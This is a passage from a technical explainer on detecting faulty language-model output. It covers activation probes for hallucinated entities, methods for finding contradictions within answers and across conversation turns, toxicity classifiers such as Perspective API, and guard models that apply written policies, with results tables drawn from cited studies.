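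Such a probe takes little compute because it uses activations the model has already computed to write the answer, and it generates no extra text. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so the probe adds about 4,000 multiplications per token to a model with 8 billion parameters.

Training it takes more work, because it requires many answers with the errors already marked. For *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label the names, dates, citations and other entities in long answers. They counted an entity as hallucinated if Claude found that the evidence didn't support it or was insufficient. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In a separate test with planted errors, the labelling system found 81% of the errors but also marked 16% of the unchanged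 entities as false.

Often only part of an entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may be only in the last digits, so the probe shouldn't learn that "born" is suspicious. Training began with every token and gradually shifted to the highest-scoring token in each entity. By the end, training required a high score on at least one token of a false entity and low scores on all tokens of a correct one.

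They also trained a stronger version that adds small adjustable components to the language model itself. These improve detection but can change what the model writes, so the training penalises such changes. The table gives AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B:

| Detector | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
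| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with added components | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The mathematics result is notable because the probes were trained only on factual answers. On long factual answers, part of the probes' lead may come from the labels. The same system labelled the training and test answers, so a probe could learn that system's labelling patterns, including its mistakes, while perplexity and semantic entropy could not.

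Even the stronger probe would raise many false alarms. On long factual answers, it caught 72% of the hallucinated entities while wrongly flagging 10% of the correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 entities were hallucinated, it would flag 72 of those and 90 correct ones, for a precision of 0.44. When Obeso and colleagues used probes to stop the model from giving doubtful answers, meaningfully reducing hallucinations also blocked about half of the correct answers.

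The probes also target invented entities more than false relations between real ones. The sentence "Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity" contains no invented entity, so there may be no single word to flag. In such cases the labelling system sometimes marked a whole phrase, so the probes get some training on these errors.

These probes may not measure the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. When Obeso and colleagues used one model's probe to judge text written by another model, AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe judged its own model's text. Much of the signal must therefore be available to any capable model that reads the answer. A developer can also use an open model's probe to check text from a closed one, though running the second model takes more computation.

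Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained probes without truth labels to predict semantic entropy from the activations of a single answer. Running such a probe takes much less compute than repeated sampling, but the probe learns to give low scores to errors that the model repeats every time.

### Accuracy by task and cost

Li and colleagues published the widest comparison of these methods, and the table shows some of their results for Llama-3.2-3B. The probe is SAPLMA, a small neural network trained on answers that GPT-4o-mini had labelled as correct or hallucinated. The last column is the time needed for up to 100 answers, averaged over four datasets.

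| Detector | Questions | Summaries | Maths | Code | Tool calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 11 |
| True-or-false question | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 174 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 4.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 441 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 444 |
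| Probe (SAPLMA) | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 4.6 |

No detector is best on every task. The probe is clearly the best on tool calls but is close to chance on summaries, where SelfCheckGPT does best. The ranking also changes with the model. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC of perplexity on tool calls rises from 0.66 to 0.83.

Results near 0.5 may overstate how well a detector works. Li and colleagues used the test set to choose whether a high or a low score from each detector would indicate an error, and none of the values in their main results is below 0.50. A detector that tended to rank correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones could therefore still appear slightly better than chance.

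The low scores for semantic entropy partly reflect how Li and colleagues implemented it. On trivia questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.71 in their test and 0.91 in Obeso and colleagues' test. Li and colleagues used five samples and replaced the usual entailment classifier with one that ran on their system. The two teams also labelled and scored the answers differently. In mathematics, the answers include worked steps, so two correct solutions may not entail each other, and the method would then put them in separate groups.

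Li and colleagues also tested Llama-3.3-70B, and access to activations again didn't guarantee better detection. On multiple-choice science questions, perplexity scored 0.81, higher than seven of the eight methods that used activations.

Repeated sampling took about 100 times as long as perplexity, mostly because the model had to write five more answers to each question. The probe was almost as fast as perplexity, but its 4.6 seconds don't include the time needed to label the training answers. The probe also performed worse with less training data. Its AUROC averaged 0.73 on four datasets with the full training sets, but only 0.58 on the same datasets in the timing test, which used at most 100 answers per dataset and trained on 60% of them. The timing test left only about 20 answers per dataset for testing, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

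## How are contradictions found within an answer or conversation?

Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT compare separate answers to the same question. A model can also contradict itself within one answer, as the shop's assistant did when it wrote "Refunds last 60 days" and then "Your 30-day limit has passed". A detector can catch this contradiction only if it establishes that both sentences are about the same thing.

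Two statements contradict each other if they can't both be true of the same thing at the same time. The pairs below only look like contradictions. To rule them out, a detector has to identify when each statement applies, what it refers to or who said it.

| First statement | Second statement | Why both can be true |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds last 30 days. | From 1 December, refunds last 60 days. | They apply at different times |
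| Refunds last 30 days. | You have 60 days for that. | "That" means an exchange |
| Refunds last 30 days. | You said that refunds last 60 days. | The second reports the customer's view |

Corrections and changes of mind also produce conflicting sentences. If the assistant writes "I said 60 days earlier, but the limit is 30", it has withdrawn its first statement. A customer who asks for a refund and later asks for an exchange instead has changed their mind.

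*TWIST* (Panda, 2026) tested whether models can tell real contradictions from apparent ones. Each model had to decide whether a draft message contradicted a conversation of several hundred turns. Of the 161 drafts, 38 contradicted the conversation and 62 only appeared to, for example because they openly acknowledged a change of mind.

| Model | What it read | Contradictions caught | Lookalikes wrongly flagged |
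|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Relevant excerpts | 100% | 50% |
| Claude | Whole conversation | 95% | 8% |
| Gemini | Relevant excerpts | 100% | 13% |
| Gemini | Whole conversation | 92% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | Relevant excerpts | 100% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | Whole conversation | 95% | 63% |

Showing the models the surrounding conversation removed most of Claude's false alarms but none of GPT-4o's. Panda's company, MindTwin, sells software for this task. Its product, by contrast, flagged only 2% of the lookalikes but caught just 42% of the contradictions. The wording of the drafts also revealed some of the answers, since GPT-4o flagged 71% of the contradictory drafts without seeing any of the conversation.

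### Comparing claims in pairs

The most direct method splits an answer into claims and runs an entailment model on every pair. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of claims:

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} = \frac{40 \times 39}{2} = 780$$

If the model wrongly flags 1% of compatible pairs, an answer with 40 claims produces about eight false flags. If the answer contains one real contradiction, a reviewer has to look through about nine flags to find it. If the errors are independent, an answer with no contradictions gets at least one false flag more than 99.9% of the time.

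*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) tested an entailment model that compared every pair of sentences in each of 414 short stories, half of which contained a planted plot hole. The model correctly judged whether a story had a plot hole 53% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many sentences that seem to conflict on their own are compatible in the context of the story.

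Grouping claims by subject reduces the number of comparisons. Eight groups of five claims contain only 80 pairs, so the same 1% error rate gives 0.8 false flags on average. But grouping misses contradictions between groups. For example, the detector would never compare "We are closed on Sundays", which belongs with opening hours, with "Bring the coat in this Sunday for your refund", which belongs with refunds.

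A search can instead choose which pairs to check. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looked for contradictions among the 1,755 clauses of a local government's staff policies, which form about 1.5 million pairs. An LLM added a sentence of context to each clause and wrote an imaginary clause that would contradict it. The software then searched for real clauses that resembled both the original and the imaginary one. This left about 31,000 pairs, which a small LLM cut to 490.

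A stronger model, GPT-5.1, then judged each remaining pair. Given only the two clauses, it found 81 of the 100 contradictions the researchers had planted and raised 29 false flags. Adding the five clauses on either side of each reduced those figures to 76 and five. These counts exclude flags that matched a planted clause with the wrong partner. The extra context often revealed an exception or showed that two rules applied to different staff. Of the 24 contradictions missed with the added context, eight had already dropped out before they reached GPT-5.1.

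The system also found five real contradictions in other organisations' policies. One university told staff in one policy to report discrimination on the "Equal Opportunity Report Form" and in another to use a form with a different name. An assistant that repeated both policies would contradict itself even though it reported its documents accurately.

### Conflicts among three or more claims

Some contradictions don't appear in any pair. Suppose the assistant makes these claims:

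1. You bought the coat on 1 March.
2. You returned it on 10 April.
3. You returned it within 30 days of buying it.

Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot, because 10 April is 40 days after 1 March. A detector that only checks statements two at a time would miss this contradiction, even if it judged every pair correctly.

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes a method that has an LLM judge the whole set of claims, then searches for the smallest group that conflicts. It splits the set in half and asks the LLM about each half. If neither half conflicts on its own, the conflict must involve claims from both, so the method keeps showing the LLM one half while it narrows down the other. It then removes as few claims as it can to resolve the conflicts it has found.

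This search can preserve more good claims than asking a model directly to remove the contradictions. On one dataset, with about 28 claims in each set, it raised the share of good claims that Claude Opus 4.6 kept from 57% to 97%. On another dataset, the model did slightly better when asked directly (98%, against 96% with the search). Every planted conflict in the first dataset was between two claims, so the gain there doesn't show that the method can find three-way conflicts like the one about the coat.

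### Asking the model for a second statement

A short answer may contain nothing that conflicts with a false claim. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, therefore made the model produce a second statement on the same subject. In one of their examples, ChatGPT had written that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on 15 August 1955. The check worked as follows:

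1. A small program extracted the subject, relation and detail from the sentence: "He", "was born", "August 15, 1955".
2. ChatGPT received the text before that sentence and the first two parts, and had to write a sentence that filled in the third. It wrote that Freeman was born in 1960.
3. An LLM judge read both sentences, explained whether they conflicted, and answered yes or no.
4. The judge removed the conflicting detail, leaving "William T. Freeman was born in the United States."

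Replacing a fact in an answer with a blank makes the model fill in that fact again without seeing what it wrote before, whereas SelfCheckGPT's new answers may leave the fact out.

In 2023, this method exposed contradictions in 17.7% of the sentences in ChatGPT's encyclopedia-style descriptions. With ChatGPT as the judge, precision was 84% and recall 83%. Recall covers only the contradictions that the second statements brought out, so it doesn't measure what share of ChatGPT's false statements the method caught. Detection used 79 times as many tokens as writing the original description.

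About a third of ChatGPT's contradictions concerned details that human annotators could not confirm or refute online, so a search-based detector would have had little evidence to check them against.

### Keeping a record across turns

Contradictory statements in a conversation may be many turns apart. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) extracts the claims from each turn and compares them with a reference document and a stored list of earlier claims. The list keeps opinions, personal statements and verified claims, and drops claims that the evidence contradicts or doesn't support.

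A short list of claims is easier to check than a long transcript, but extracting the claims can remove information that the detector needs. In one example, one extracted claim is that the assistant has a brother in the city, and another is that the assistant has a brother out of town. On their own, these claims could describe two brothers, but the full conversation may make clear that there is only one.

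Lewis and colleagues measured the effect on 500 dialogues, half of which included a speaker contradicting an earlier statement of their own. They compared using the stored list alone, using the list with the full dialogue, and using an ordinary LLM judge given only the dialogue.

| Model | Recall, list only | Recall, list and dialogue | Recall, ordinary judge | Precision, ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
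| GPT-5 | 15% | 86% | 87% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 83% | 64% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21% | 61% | 52% | 87% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53% | 78% | 75% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 31% | 94% | 52% |

GPT-5 did best reading the dialogue without the list, but the list helped GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 find contradictions they otherwise missed. Llama's 94% recall is misleading because the model also flagged most of the dialogues that had no contradictions.

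GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 8% of the dialogues that contained no contradiction. At that rate, if only 50 of 1,000 conversations contained a contradiction, its precision would fall to 0.36.

Other systems store the record more formally. *SKG-Eval* (2026) builds a graph of facts that grows with each turn, and uses a filter to separate the model's inconsistencies from changes the user authorised. Its contradiction test contains only six dialogues, so the evidence for it is limited. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) translates a model's answers into logical formulas and uses a solver to check whether they can all be true together. In principle, this would catch the conflict about the coat if the translation was correct.

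### Reading a long text at once

A model with a large enough context window can check an entire document for contradictions at once. This avoids choosing which pairs of passages to compare, but the model still has to detect conflicts between passages that may be far apart.

Models from 2024 and early 2025 did much worse as texts got longer. On the stories used by Sclar and colleagues, which averaged 731 words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly judged whether a story had a plot hole 76% of the time. Nine English undergraduates had the same accuracy on a sample of 50 stories, with higher precision than the best models but lower recall. The students mostly overlooked details, while the models misread the plot, for example by treating a character's bluff as an inconsistency. On stories averaging 2,703 words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell to 56%, and the best model, o1, reached 61%.

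Asking a model to list every contradiction can also produce many false alarms. Sami and colleagues gave Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick one whole policy document at a time. The models found more than 90% of the planted contradictions within documents, but fewer than 14% of their flags were right.

Researchers disagree about which contradictions are hardest to find. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), contradictions inside a single document were generally the hardest, with accuracy between 0.6% and 45.6%. Sami and colleagues found the opposite on a local government's policies, where their models caught 82–94% of the contradictions within a document but 55–59% of those between documents. *LegalWiz* (2025) also found contradictions between documents difficult, and got its best balance of precision and recall by combining an entailment model with an LLM. These results may differ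 because the tasks differed, since the models in *CLASH* received pairs that were likely to contradict each other and didn't have to find them.

### Contradictions in long stories

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests on text written by LLMs. They gave models 2,000 story prompts, most asking for 8,000 to 10,000 words, and sorted the errors into five categories with 19 subtypes. Their automatic checker uses OpenAI's o4-mini. It searches a story for suspicious passages in each category, compares them in pairs, and quotes both passages when it reports a contradiction.

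To validate the checker, Li and colleagues had another LLM write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors, 200 in each category. Two professional web novelists searched the same stories for errors.

| Category | Example | Found by checker | Found by novelists (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | A character forgets someone she knows | 61% | 24% |
| Factual detail | Green eyes become brown | 63% | 7% |
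| Narrative and style | The narrator switches from "I" to "he" | 35% | 9% |
| Timeline and plot | Snow falls on a hot July afternoon | 60% | 20% |
| World-building | A wizard breaks the rules of magic | 57% | 9% |
| All | | 55% | 14% |

The checker's precision was 88%, compared with 66% for the novelists. (The novelists' overall recall is 17.1% in the paper's text but 13.9% in its table.) The novelists received $1 per story and finished all 200 within two days, so their scores are probably a poor guide to what a careful editor would find. Some of the checker's 72 flags counted as false may have been real mistakes the LLM made while writing the stories.

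The number of errors that the checker found varied widely between models:

| Model | Errors found per 10,000 words |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.45 |

The true rates are probably higher, because the checker missed 45% of the planted errors. Some of the errors, such as an abandoned subplot or a sudden change of tone, aren't strictly contradictions because they don't make two statements incompatible. The checker also can't recognise a deliberate contradiction, such as a lie that the ending exposes.

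Contradictions about geography were, on average, 31% of the story's length away from the original fact, so a detector that compared only neighbouring paragraphs would miss many of them. For two Qwen models, passages with errors had 12% and 19% higher token entropy than the stories as a whole, so a developer could check high-entropy passages first.

### Which statement is false?

A contradiction proves that at least one of the statements is false, but it doesn't show which one, and both may be false. Freeman was born in 1957, so both of ChatGPT's dates were wrong. Both statements were also false in 63% of the ChatGPT contradictions that Mündler and colleagues examined.

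A detector that resolves contradictions by removing as few claims as possible can remove the wrong one. Suppose the assistant tells a customer who bought a coat on 1 March that "refunds last 60 days", that "you have until 30 April", and that "refunds last 30 days". Deleting the last claim restores consistency with a single change, but it was the only true one. The detector needs the refund document to choose correctly.

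An answer can be consistent and still be wrong throughout. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, checking answers with a solver typically raised a measure of how consistent they were with each other by 0.30 to 0.35, while accuracy on the individual questions sometimes barely changed.

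## How do classifiers detect toxic language?

Toxicity classifiers learn from people's ratings of comments. The shop's insult, "Only an idiot loses a receipt", contains no claim to check, so whether it is toxic depends on how readers take it.

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free web service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. A website or researcher sends it a text and gets back scores from 0 to 1 for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as insult, profanity and threat. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Jigsaw plans to close it on 31 December 2026.

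### From ratings to scores

According to Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a toxic comment is one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Between three and ten raters said whether each training comment was toxic, and the share who said yes became its label. If six out of ten raters called a comment toxic, the label was 0.6. (These details come from a copy of Jigsaw's documentation published by the moderation tool ModsysML.)

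*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes how a later version of the model learned from such labels. The model was first trained to fill in missing stretches of text, half from online comments and messages and half from web pages. It was then trained on 38 million labelled records, heavily skewed towards English. It processes individual bytes and has no fixed vocabulary, which helps it handle misspellings such as "id1ot".

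For a comment with label $y$, a prediction of $p$ gets the penalty

$$L = -\left[y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

and training adjusts the model to make the total penalty small. With a label of 0.6, the penalty is 0.67 if the model predicts 0.6 and 0.98 if it predicts 0.9. The model therefore does best by predicting the share of raters who would object.

A score of 0.8 is meant to estimate that eight out of ten readers would find the comment toxic. Jigsaw's documentation, quoted in a discussion on GitHub, gives "You are an idiot" as an example. The score doesn't measure severity, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half of readers miss.

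Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues argue that even this reading is too generous, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. If 80% of the comments with a certain score are toxic in such a dataset, about 17% of the comments with that score would be toxic on a website where only 5% of all comments are. They add that raters could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone, although the public definition also requires it to be likely to drive people away.

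### Turning a score into a flag

Suppose the shop's insult scores 0.85. Comment software from the Coral Project rejects anything above 0.8 by default, so it would block the sentence, while a site with a threshold of 0.9 would publish it. Jigsaw's documentation suggests that a site with few moderators might hold only comments that score 0.9 or more. A site with a large team could review everything and spend extra time on scores between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is uncertain.

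Researchers also have to choose a threshold. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of comments on German newspaper sites, used thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 and counted a comment as hate speech if any of six attributes exceeded the threshold. One of the attributes is profanity, so a harmless comment with a swear word could count as hate speech.

The best threshold can be far from the recommended range. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) examined discussions of otome games, romance games aimed mainly at women. Perspective reached its highest F1 at thresholds of 0.28 for Chinese posts on Weibo and 0.20 for English posts on Reddit. Its precision at those thresholds was only 0.37 and 0.25, even though the researchers chose the thresholds using the same posts they used for testing.

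### Why classifiers misjudge harmless and hostile text

Soon after the launch, users found that Perspective rated harmless sentences as toxic if they mentioned certain groups. One example in Fortune (2017) was "I am a gay black woman". Jigsaw had already checked the raters' labels for accuracy. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that a second audit found most of the training comments mentioning race, religion or gender were toxic. The model would therefore learn to associate the word "gay" with abuse even if every label were correct.

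Jigsaw added training data to reduce this bias, and Lees and colleagues describe the 2022 model as reasonably unbiased across several languages. Jigsaw still warns in its documentation that words such as "black", "muslim" and "feminist" sometimes raise the score.

Dialect can mislead a classifier in a similar way. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that academic classifiers disproportionately flagged African-American English, and later studies found that Perspective did too. In 2021, Dias Oliva and colleagues found that Perspective also flagged too much LGBTQIA+ content, including slurs that group members had reclaimed.

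Quoted insults cause false alarms because the text still contains the rude words. "Your assistant called me an idiot, and I'd like an apology" is a reasonable complaint, but it repeats the assistant's insult. Perspective scores each text without considering the speaker, the target or the earlier conversation. It can also miss an insult that uses no rude words, such as "Did a grown-up help you buy the coat?"

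*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error in five commercial services in 2024, using sets of texts that were half hateful and half harmless. The hateful texts in one set, Civil Comments, are mostly explicit, while those in another, ToxiGen, many of them machine-written, express prejudice indirectly.

| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed |
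|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

(OpenAI's reported accuracy on ToxiGen, 70.3%, implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful texts, so one of the two figures must be wrong.)

Perspective's errors on ToxiGen were partly due to the threshold. Its AUROC was 0.83, so it usually ranked hateful texts above harmless ones, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful ones. The researchers kept only texts on which all the annotators agreed, so these error rates exclude the texts that people find hardest to judge.

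Some errors were concentrated in texts about particular groups. Google's general moderation service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Since 200 of the texts were harmless, the service wrongly flagged at least 185.

Language models can have similar biases. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added markers of the speaker's ethnicity to texts and found that this changed some of the models' verdicts on whether a text was hateful. Larger models changed their verdicts less often.

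### One tool for labels, filters and grades

Perspective also became a standard research tool. Of the 241 papers surveyed in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, 83 used it as a baseline for other detectors, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter training text for language models and 61 used it to evaluate language models. The remaining 18 critiqued it.

Jigsaw updated the model without letting researchers keep using an old version. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues used a newer version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings used to test whether language models continue them offensively. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used benchmark, although the models' answers were the same.

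Using the same tool at several stages can hide its errors. Suppose Perspective wrongly flags harmless sentences in African-American English, and a developer uses it to filter training text. The language model then trains on less of the dialect and may become worse at processing it. If the developer also uses Perspective to grade the model's answers, the model gets a good score, partly because it seldom writes in that dialect. Researchers also trained and tested new toxicity classifiers on Perspective's scores, so copying its mistakes could improve a classifier's result.

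Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it. Its closed competitors may be no better. The researchers released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that developers can still compare new classifiers with it after the closure, when nobody will be able to obtain scores for new texts.

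### What replaces Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that demand for a standalone tool has fallen and that Jigsaw offers no direct migration support. *Google Perspective API*, a page from the forum software maker Discourse, recommends general LLMs instead.

Another option is a moderation endpoint, a web service that checks text against a company's own categories. OpenAI's is free and has 13 categories, but the company can change the underlying model, so results may again shift. Developers can avoid this by downloading an open classifier such as Detoxify and keeping one version. But Detoxify was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it reflects much of Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and according to its documentation, it rates profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone.

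A developer can also give an LLM a definition of toxicity and ask for a verdict. (Guard models can likewise take a written policy.) The otome study compared this approach with existing services, and with COLD, an open classifier for Chinese:

| Detector | Chinese: precision | Chinese: recall | English: precision | English: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
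| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| COLD | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The best LLMs performed far better, but the comparison favored them because their prompt included five examples, while the OpenAI endpoint detects categories such as hate and self-harm, which don't cover ordinary rudeness. Larger models weren't always better. GPT-4o missed 90% of the toxic English posts, while the smaller GPT-4o mini missed 22% with the same prompt design.

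Different LLMs can also apply the same definition very differently. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 766 Reddit posts about AI, along with Perspective's definition of toxicity and rules for borderline cases. Human annotators had labelled 112 of the posts, or 15%, as toxic. The share flagged in this table is calculated from each model's precision and recall.

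| Model | Precision | Recall | Share of posts flagged | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 0.73 | 0.38 | 8% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.73 | 0.79 | 16% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.61 | 0.89 | 21% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.50 | 0.98 | 29% | 0.58 |

A researcher who used GPT-5-mini would conclude that toxic posts were almost four times as common as one who used GLM-4-32B would.

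Most of this evidence comes from human-written comments and may not apply to language model output. *HateBench* (2025) reports that detectors, including Perspective, did worse on hate speech written by newer language models.

### How far systems disagree

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems, including moderation endpoints and general LLMs, on identical sentences about 125 groups. The systems differed systematically in what they treated as harmful. Some sentences put a slur into a compliment, such as "All [slur] are great people". According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation endpoint still treated the slur as harmful, while other systems seemed to give more weight to the positive sentiment. Neither approach is obviously wrong, since a news site might want to block every slur, while a forum for a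 group that has reclaimed the word might not.

*Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues, 2026) compared four classifiers' judgments of the same language model answers. Agreement (kappa) was below 0.20 for most pairs of classifiers and reached at most 0.38. These figures exaggerate the disagreement about toxicity because the classifiers were designed to detect different things. Perspective looks for offensive language, for example, while another classifier checks whether a model complied with a harmful request. A polite answer explaining how to make a weapon could correctly pass the first check and fail the second.

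Results also vary by language. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* cites a 2021 test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Perspective also rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A single threshold would therefore miss abuse in Hindi and raise extra false alarms in German. In the otome study, DeepSeek-V3 was the best detector for Chinese and GPT-4o mini was the best for English, so a developer serving both groups may need to test, or even use, a different model for each language.

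### When the raters disagree

People also disagree about what is toxic, partly because of their experiences. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had personally experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic.

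In *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, raters judged more comments to be toxic when they could see the surrounding conversation, and their judgements varied with their gender, age and political orientation. The choice of raters can therefore change the reference labels and, as a result, a detector's measured accuracy.

Many datasets reduce the ratings to one majority label. The practical argument for this is that the shop's software must either send a reply or block it. A single label also makes precision and recall easy to calculate and limits the influence of a careless rater.

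A majority label treats a comment that six out of ten raters found toxic the same as one that all ten did. It also records a comment as harmless if four out of ten objected, even if those four were the only raters from the group the comment insulted. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues want scores to reflect how much people agree, so that contested cases remain visible.

Keeping the distribution of ratings requires more raters. If readers are evenly split on a comment, three randomly chosen raters will all agree a quarter of the time, which makes the comment look uncontroversial. With ten raters, the chance is about 0.2%. The distribution also includes disagreement caused by mistakes, along with sincere differences of opinion.

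It seems better to store the individual ratings and choose a decision rule later, because a developer can't recover the ratings from a majority label. Jigsaw's labels preserve the share of raters who objected, but not who they were. Jigsaw did release individual annotations for Civil Comments, and suggested that giving some annotators more weight because of their expertise or background might improve accuracy, as VentureBeat reported. That weighting requires personal information about the annotators, and publishing it could put people from targeted groups at risk.

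## How well do models apply a written policy?

A toxicity classifier applies the definition of toxicity it learned in training. It can't learn a rule specific to one shop, such as "Never promise compensation", from public collections of labelled comments. To enforce such rules, a developer needs a guard model that learns them in training or reads them each time it checks an answer.

### Fixed categories and written rules

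Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard were each trained on prompts and answers labelled according to a fixed list of harms. DynaGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard were trained to apply whatever rules the operator supplies.

| Guard model | What it reads | What it returns | To change a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Prompt or answer | Safe or unsafe, with a category | Label new examples and retrain |
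| Qwen3Guard | Prompt or answer | Safe, controversial or unsafe | Label new examples and retrain |
| DynaGuard | Conversation and the operator's rules | Pass or fail, with an optional explanation | Edit the rules |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text and the operator's policy | Labels that the policy defines, with its reasoning | Edit the policy |

Qwen3Guard still applied its own categories when Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave it custom rules in *AdaGuard*, although an unrelated paper with the same name (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the models that read policies at run time. On DynaBench, a test set from DynaGuard's developers, the larger Qwen3Guard model caught six of 267 violations and DynaGuard-8B caught 184. Many of Qwen3Guard's "safe" verdicts were reasonable under its own categories, because DynaBench includes rules such as "Never use emojis", which a list of harms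 wouldn't cover.

A written rule is quick to edit, but a guard model may not change its verdict to match. In a test case from *Jev-Guard* (2026), an agent asked to keep some data for 90 days, which the policy allowed. When the researchers cut the limit to 30 days, the guard still returned "compliant". This is a single case, but it suggests that a team should test each edited rule on answers from both sides of the new limit.

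Training a classifier still has advantages when the rules seldom change. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. It also runs faster.

### SafePyramid's three levels

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply policies they have never seen. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, which average 12.8 turns and cover ten areas such as privacy, fraud and academic integrity. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty. The 3,000 policies contain 61,699 distinct rules, and the model has to name every rule the chatbot broke.

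At level 0, each rule is independent of the others. Some rules concern the topic of the conversation but are unrelated to what the chatbot did. These rules test whether the model flags a rule merely because it sounds relevant. A policy has 16 rules on average, and the chatbot breaks between five and six of them.

Level 1 adds exceptions and conditions, for an average of 29 rules. The shop might add the exception "The assistant may confirm a voucher that a manager has approved", which would allow some promises of compensation. It might also add the condition "If the customer mentions legal action, do not discuss refunds", which would forbid an otherwise acceptable answer.

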